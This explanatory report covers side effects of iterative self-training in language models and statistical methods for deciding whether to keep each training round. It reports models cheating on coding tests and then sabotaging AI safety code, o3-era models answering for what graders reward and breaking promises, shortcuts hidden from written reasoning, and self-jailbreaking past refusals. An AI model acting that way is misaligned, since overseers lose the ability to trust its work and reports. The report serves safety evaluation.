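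Reasoning models can become less likely to refuse harmful requests even when they still recognise them as harmful. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) found that models trained on harmless maths or code, including some trained only with reinforcement learning, often identified a request as harmful but then justified helping, for example by assuming that the user had an innocent purpose. Including 50 examples of safety reasoning in training brought one model's refusal rate above 95%. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, training on 1,000 pairs of safer and less safe answers after self-play had a smaller effect, raising Qwen2.5-7B's HarmBench score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original 64.0%.

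*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) also argues on theoretical grounds that isolated self-training loops must lose safe behaviour. If a behaviour has probability P, a batch of N samples contains no example of it with probability (1 − P)^N. With P at 0.1% and N at 1,000, that happens 37% of the time, and the next update then has nothing that directly maintains the behaviour. To conclude that the behaviour declines, the paper assumes that a behaviour's probability falls by a fixed proportion when there are no related examples. Maths data contain almost no refusals, so if the assumption always held, the models trained by Khattar and colleagues should have become clearly less safe.

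The evidence supports testing refusals after self-training, especially when the starting model already has safeguards. It doesn't show that self-training weakens safeguards more than ordinary fine-tuning does, and the one direct comparison suggests it weakens them less.

### How goblins spread through OpenAI's models

Self-training can also spread an unwanted stylistic habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI investigated. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for the investigation to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but neither increase seemed alarming at the time.

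The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that it was concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy's instructions were to be playful and to undercut pretension. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response used the word about 78 times as often as other responses did.

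The instructions explained part of this, but a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality had unintentionally made it worse. OpenAI compared outputs from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. The reward tended to give higher scores to the outputs with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet the habit also spread to responses without them. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the instructions, though they started from a much lower level without them.

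OpenAI thinks that reusing the models' outputs in training strengthened their habit of mentioning creatures. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned creatures, and the model then produced more answers like these. Some of its outputs became examples for later supervised fine-tuning. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, but most mentions of frogs were appropriate.

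OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause of the creature mentions. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress these mentions in Codex, its coding tool.

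This is close to iterative self-training, because outputs shaped by a reward became training data for a later model. The process was less regular than the loops used in research, since it involved several rewards, other data and human decisions between models. OpenAI didn't report training a version without the reused outputs, so it's unclear from its account how much of the spread came from them rather than from the original reward.

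### Traits that pass through unrelated data

OpenAI could find mentions of goblins by searching for words, but *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) shows that a trait can also pass from one model to another through data that seem unrelated to it. In one experiment, the researchers told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it write number sequences. They removed anything that wasn't a valid sequence, then fine-tuned another copy of the original model on the rest. That copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before fine-tuning. Harmful tendencies also passed from a misaligned model through filtered number sequences.

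The effect usually did not occur unless the teacher, the model that wrote the data, started from the same base model as the student.

A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount d, and J records how the student's outputs on a prompt change with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J·d. Training the student to match them changes its weights by η · Jᵀ(J·d), where η is the step size. The dot product of this change with d is

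η · ‖J·d‖² ≥ 0.

In this idealised case, the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompt is about. If the two models start from unrelated weights, the difference between them isn't small, so the calculation doesn't apply.

Self-training meets the condition, but the effect matters most in loops that reset to the original model each round. In these STaR-style loops, the original model trains on text from a later model that descends from it, so a trait that developed in round three could pass to the reset model through correct maths solutions that never mention the trait. In a loop that accumulates updates, the model starts each round by training on text it generated itself, so it already has the trait. Filtering the text for suspicious words may fail in either kind of loop.

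Cloud and colleagues deliberately gave their teachers strong traits and tested single transfers from teacher to student. Their results show that a self-training loop could pass on hidden traits, but they don't show how much of the small changes in an ordinary round the next model would pick up.

### From cheating on tests to broader misconduct

A habit of exploiting the reward may have wider effects than a verbal tic. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a pretrained model information on how to cheat on coding tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where those tricks worked. One trick was to end the program early so that failed tests looked like passes.

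As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to the coding tasks. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the project 12% of the time. Safety training on ordinary conversations improved its behaviour in chat, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting worked better. It still cheated, but it misbehaved much less in other tasks. The researchers think this breaks a link the model had learned between cheating and misconduct in general.

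The training method resembles self-training because the model learned from its own high-scoring attempts. A STaR-style loop with weak tests would also select solutions that cheat. But the researchers gave the model knowledge of the tricks and chose vulnerable tasks, so the experiment shows what can happen after a model learns to cheat and provides little evidence of how often models will learn to do so.

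### Learning what the grader wants

A model may also learn to do what it believes the grader rewards, even when users or developers want something else. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency, which they call reward-seeking, during a training run of OpenAI's o3. In one case, a late version of a model was asked for a random odd number, but stray text next to the request described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

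The researchers didn't want to rely on claims in the prompt, because a model may distrust them. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented articles and papers. One copy learned that graders reward a certain coding style while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. For a style f,

grader gap = share using f when the grader prefers it − share using f when the other authority prefers it.

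If the first copy uses the style in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points.

They applied this to several versions saved during a reinforcement learning run that trained o3's abilities without safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow, while preferences between other authorities changed less and stayed near zero. The model's honesty also came to depend more on what it believed graders reward. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task. Whether the late version kept its promise depended much more on whether it believed that graders reward honesty or finishing the task. A test that pressed the model to falsify reports gave a similar result.

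Højmark and colleagues checked the method on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to exploit rewards. The average gap rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, but much less for Kimi K2.5, whose tendency to exploit rewards was weaker after training. The method therefore seems to detect the tendency it is meant to measure.

This run closely resembles self-training because it repeatedly rewarded the model's own outputs. It shows that reward-seeking can grow during such training. However, it was one continuous run, with no comparison that varied the reward or the number of rounds, so it can't show which part of the training caused the growth.

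Trying to train bad behaviour away can hide it. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

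Google's example comes from one training run rather than repeated rounds of self-training. A self-training loop could create the same pressure if it discarded solutions whose reasoning mentions a shortcut but kept solutions that take the same shortcut without mentioning it. Each round would then train the model on solutions that leave the shortcut out of their reasoning.

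## Testing each round and deciding whether to keep it

The target score doesn't show side effects, so a developer needs other tests to decide whether to keep a round. Much of the work comes before training starts:

1. List the abilities to protect, and set the largest acceptable fall in each.
2. Save the models to compare against, including the original model and the one that enters the first round.
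3. Set aside test questions that the loop never uses, either for training or for choosing answers.
4. After every round, run the same tests with the same prompts, settings and judge.
5. Repeat the whole loop with several random seeds.
6. Keep the round, roll back to an earlier model or change the loop.

Writing the list first makes it harder to explain away any scores that fall. Each ability also needs its own score. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured how harmful training data change a model's behaviour. In a preliminary run, the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not change, although two of the seven shifted clearly.

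| Side effect | Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower answers | Pass@1 and pass@k, plus variety among correct answers | Pass@k falls while pass@1 rises |
| Forgetting | Benchmarks outside the trained task | More answers go from right to wrong than from wrong to right |
| Lost calibration | Confidence compared with accuracy, and questions with no answer | Confidence rises faster than accuracy, or "I don't know" becomes rarer |
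| Weaker refusals | Harmful and harmless requests | The model refuses fewer harmful requests or more harmless ones |
| Habits of style | Answer length and word counts | Length or the use of a word rises round after round |

For reasoning models, the refusal tests should be run both with reasoning on and with it off. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the same model's answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew.

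Kaplan also compares each unchanged model with itself, using two independent sets of answers. The difference should be close to zero, and its spread shows how much apparent change is noise. A judge with a constant bias can still detect change, because the bias affects both models' scores and mostly cancels. A self-judge can't be used to measure change this way, because it changes with every round.

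When a developer uses held-out questions to choose between models, the chosen model's score on those questions tends to be too high. If five models are equally good and each score has a standard error of one point, the best score will be about 1.2 points too high on average. Testing the chosen model on a second set of questions, unused until the choice is final, avoids this bias.

### Re-reading the self-rewarding benchmarks

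*Self-Rewarding Language Models* shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Most of the models' scores on general benchmarks stayed close to the baseline scores, so Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models "did not lose ability". Their table compares M3, the model after two rounds of self-training, with M1, which was fine-tuned only on the seed data, and with Llama 2 before fine-tuning.

The last two columns give the change in score, measured in standard errors. If the two scores, p₁ and p₂, are treated as independent, the standard error of their difference on n questions is √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n]. If nothing has changed, a difference of more than two standard errors occurs about 5% of the time. The test sizes come from *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) and apply only if Yuan and colleagues used the standard tests.

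| Benchmark | Questions | Llama 2 | M1 | M3 | M3 against M1 | M3 against Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 1,165 | 57.40 | 57.51 | 53.13 | −2.1 | −2.1 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 10,042 | 85.30 | 84.99 | 83.29 | −3.3 | −3.9 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 1,319 | 56.80 | 60.27 | 57.70 | −1.3 | +0.5 |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 3,610 | 25.30 | 35.48 | 31.86 | −3.3 | +6.2 |
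| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 14,042 | 68.90 | 69.34 | 69.37 | +0.1 | +0.9 |

Four of the five scores fell from M1 to M3, three of them by more than two standard errors. M3 scored lower than Llama 2 only on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, and it scored more than six standard errors higher on Natural Questions. The conclusion therefore depends on the baseline. Someone choosing between Llama 2 and M3 should compare those two, but the difference between them includes gains from fine-tuning on the seed data, which had already raised the Natural Questions score by 10 points before the first round. M1 is the right baseline for judging the self-training loop itself.

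An appendix lists four more benchmarks. From M1 to M3, ARC-Easy fell from 78.14 to 72.35, SIQA from 53.02 to 49.28 and PIQA from 82.92 to 80.79, while OBQA rose from 57.60 to 58.40. Across all nine benchmarks, seven scores fell, each in both rounds, and six ended below Llama 2. Scores on the two ARC tests and HellaSwag fell relative to both M1 and Llama 2, so it is too generous to say that the model "did not lose ability".

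M1's maths score may also be unusually high for a baseline. M1 scored 60.27 on GSM8K, while a model fine-tuned on the same seed answers, but without the 1,630 grading examples, scored only 50.72. If M1's score was partly luck in training, some of the later fall was a return to normal. The standard errors don't measure that luck because they cover only the choice of test questions. Yuan and colleagues trained each model once, so their results don't show how much scores vary between random seeds.

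### Sample size and false alarms

The number of questions per model needed to detect a fall of δ, when accuracy is near p and the test treats the models' scores as independent, is about

n = 2p(1 − p) · (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ².

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real fall of that size, at 80%. For a two-point fall near 50% accuracy, n is about 9,800. With GSM8K's 1,319 questions, the smallest fall the test can detect this reliably is about 5.5 points. M3's 2.6-point fall on GSM8K is smaller than that, so the result is inconclusive and doesn't show that accuracy was unchanged.

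Running many tests makes false alarms more likely. If nothing has changed, 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). A simple correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With five benchmarks, a difference must then be about 2.6 standard errors to be significant. M3's falls on HellaSwag and Natural Questions exceed this, but its fall on ARC-Challenge doesn't. *evalci* (2026) re-analysed a public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant after correction.

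Sampling adds more noise. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each and found that pass@1 varied by 5 to 15 points with the random seed, with the largest swings on competitions with only 30 or 40 problems. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends averaging several answers to each question. If difficulty is spread evenly, averaging four answers instead of using one halves the variance of a model's score. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this can change the behaviour the test is meant to measure.

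### Comparing answers question by question

When two models answer the same questions, comparing them one question at a time removes much of the noise. Both models tend to get easy questions right and very hard ones wrong, so those questions provide little evidence about which model is better. Only the questions that exactly one model answers correctly can show a difference.

Suppose that after a round of training, 60 of 1,000 answers have gone from right to wrong and 35 from wrong to right, so the score has fallen by 2.5 points. With accuracy near 50%, an unpaired test gives a standard error of 2.2 points, so the fall looks like noise. A paired test uses only the 95 answers that changed. If changes in either direction were equally likely, 60 or more of the 95 would go from right to wrong only about 0.7% of the time, so the model has probably got worse.

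This is the exact one-sided McNemar test, which *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) applies to language models. If a share f of the answers to n questions switches between right and wrong, the variance of the difference in scores is about f/n. Detecting a two-point fall with 80% power takes about 2,000 questions instead of 9,800 when f is 10%, and about 4,700 when f is 24%. Yuan and colleagues' tables give only average scores, so readers can't run a paired test on them.

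Paired tests can detect very small losses. In one experiment by Kübler and colleagues, a more efficient way of running Llama-3.3-70B lowered its accuracy by 0.29 points over 20,282 questions. The drop was statistically significant with a paired standard error of 0.14 points, whereas an unpaired standard error would have been about 0.49 points. But tiny rounding differences can also change answers, even when the same model is rerun or moved to different hardware or software. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they changed whether the answer was marked correct on 1.3% to 2.8% of questions. Changed answers are therefore evidence of harm only if more of them got worse than got better.

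Kübler and colleagues also offer three ways to combine several benchmarks into one decision. The first pools all the changed answers, which works best when a loss is spread over many tasks. The second takes the benchmark with the clearest drop and uses simulation to estimate how often a drop that clear would occur by chance, which suits side effects confined to one skill. The third, Fisher's method, combines the p-values from the separate tests and is a compromise between the other two. They flag a model if any of the three methods gives a p-value below 5%, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate to at most 15%.

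These calculations assume that the questions are independent, which is not true when several questions are about the same passage. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on the reading test DROP.

### What another seed would do

A paired test can show that a particular model is worse than another. That is enough for a developer deciding whether to release the model, but it doesn't show that the training method usually causes such a decline.

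In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) measured how much the training seed matters when fine-tuning models to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, which set the initial values of the added weights and the order of the data. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 questions. The 7.7-point gap between the highest and lowest scores is larger than the usual error bar for a test of that size, 3.4 points either way, would suggest. They estimate that detecting a 6.3-point difference between two methods with 90% power would take about 11 seeds per method, and a 3.2-point difference about 40.

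The spread between seeds can be much smaller. When Madaan and colleagues pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their initial weights, the standard deviation was 0.8 points on ARC-Challenge and 0.2 on HellaSwag. M3's 4.4-point fall on ARC-Challenge would be far too large to result from the choice of seed if self-rewarding varied that little, but unremarkable if it varied as much as the Greek experiment, where the standard deviation was also 4.4 points. Finding out which applies would require repeating the self-rewarding loop.

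Safety scores also vary between training runs on the same data. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small Llama model's harmfulness scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across five runs. Harmfulness still rose substantially in every case, so the direction of the effect was much more certain than its size.

Each repeat of a self-training loop should start from the first round and sample new answers. Repeating only the last round would miss the differences that build up as each model generates the next one's training data. A few seeds can reveal a large, consistent loss, but they don't reliably rank similar methods. Lin's 14-point advantage, for example, shrank to about 2 points.

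### Lost skills and hidden ones

When a score falls, the model may have lost the skill or may still have it but fail to show it. The easiest way to check is to read the answers that went from right to wrong. In the Greek experiment, the low-scoring run left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos therefore report this failure separately from accuracy. Harmon and colleagues used a language model as a judge to find correct answers that a simple program had missed.

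M3's lower score on Natural Questions might have a similar cause. The benchmark counts an answer as correct only if it matches the key exactly, and M3's answers to everyday prompts had more than doubled in length. But ARC and HellaSwag are scored by which option the model gives the highest probability, so longer answers can't explain M3's lower scores on them. Yuan and colleagues caution that this kind of scoring may not reflect what the models can do.

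If the format is fine, brief retraining can show whether the knowledge is still there. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested this with invented biographies:

1. They trained a model on facts about 100,000 made-up people, then taught it to answer questions about them.
2. They trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.
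3. They retrained it briefly on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half.

Accuracy on the other half recovered to nearly 100%, and to 96% even after all the training on new people. The model must have kept these facts, because it couldn't have worked them out from facts about other invented people. The fall and the recovery were measured slightly differently, but that can't explain so large a gap. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) reports that retraining on just 50 to 100 examples for one to three passes is often enough to reverse it.

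The test is harder to interpret for skills that a few examples can teach. Zheng and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that changed its identity to an assistant that always obeys. Its safety score fell from 100% to 0%, and training on ten examples of refusals brought it back to about 99%. The old safeguards may have survived, or the model may have learned a new habit of refusing. Testing the model on harmless requests would help distinguish these explanations, since a crude new habit would probably make it refuse some of those too. For other skills, a developer can give the same retraining to a model that never had the skill and measure how much it learns.

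Test results can also depend on when in a round the model is tested. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found cases where training only on new facts made recall of old facts collapse, partly recover and then slowly decline. They suggest that early training shifts the model's internal representations of all the old facts in the same direction, which disrupts recall but preserves the differences between them. Once the model has learned the new facts, further training reverses most of this shift, while small changes to the representations of individual facts build up and cause lasting loss. A low score partway through a round could therefore reflect a temporary drop, and a score taken during the recovery could miss the start of lasting loss.

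Whether a skill is lost or only hidden matters mainly for choosing how to fix it, because a few examples can restore a format or a hidden skill but not a lost fact.

### Controls that isolate repetition

To show that repeated rounds caused a loss, a developer needs two models for comparison. One is trained in a single round on as much data as the whole loop used, all written by the starting model. The other is trained on outside data, such as answers written by people. Both must have the same number of updates and the same learning rate as the loop.

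Suppose a model's score on a protected skill falls from 70% to 65% over three rounds. If the single-round model scores 68%, repetition accounts for three of the five points lost. If the model trained on outside data scores 64%, the loop did slightly less harm than ordinary fine-tuning. Like any others, these differences need to be checked with paired tests and repeated seeds.

Yuan and colleagues don't report two controls for the self-rewarding experiment: a one-round control, in which M1 writes and grades all 10,906 preference pairs at once, and an outside control, in which people rank the same number of pairs. Without these controls, M3's losses might come from preference training in general. The second round also used 75% more pairs than the first, so a larger loss in that round wouldn't show that damage speeds up with repetition.

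A model can appear to forget little only because it has learned little, so the developer should also save checkpoints throughout each run and compare forgetting across runs at checkpoints with the same score on the target task.

Another control assigns rewards at random and keeps everything else the same. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used this control when they added reinforcement learning to their Greek model. The share of answers that skipped the requested format fell from 24% to 2.5% with the real reward but stayed flat with the random one, so the improvement came from the reward. In a self-training loop, a loss that also appears with random scores can't be due to what the real score rewards. To test for a faulty reward, the developer can run the loop with true answers instead of the model's own judgments.

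### Keep, roll back or change

A test of statistical significance doesn't show whether a fall in score is small enough to accept. Suppose the largest acceptable fall is two points, the measured fall is one point, and 10% of answers changed between right and wrong. With 1,000 questions, the 95% interval runs from a gain of one point to a fall of three, so the true fall may be too large even though the measured one isn't significant. With 10,000 questions, the interval runs from a fall of 0.4 points to a fall of 1.6. The fall is then significant but acceptable, and the developer can keep the round.

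If the whole interval is beyond the limit, the round has failed. If the interval crosses the limit, the developer needs more questions or more answers per question before deciding. The limit should apply to the total fall since the start of the loop.

Rolling back means discarding the failed round's outputs as well as its weights, because training on those outputs could bring the same habits back. OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins partly because they were trained on earlier outputs that did so. The next attempt also needs a change that fits the side effect. For example, fresher samples or replay of earlier data can reduce forgetting, and training less on problems the model already solves can help preserve variety. Rerunning the same round with a new seed and keeping whichever result passes would only pick out a lucky run.

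Rolling back automatically on a noisy score may not help. Lin also tested a simpler version of the between-round control described earlier, using a noisy training score to decide when to roll back. After three rounds of 50 steps, pass@1 averaged 15.7% with this rule and 22.5% without it, over five seeds each. The intervals overlap, so the rule may not have done harm, but there is no sign that it helped. A rule based on a large held-out test would be more likely to distinguish real improvement from chance.
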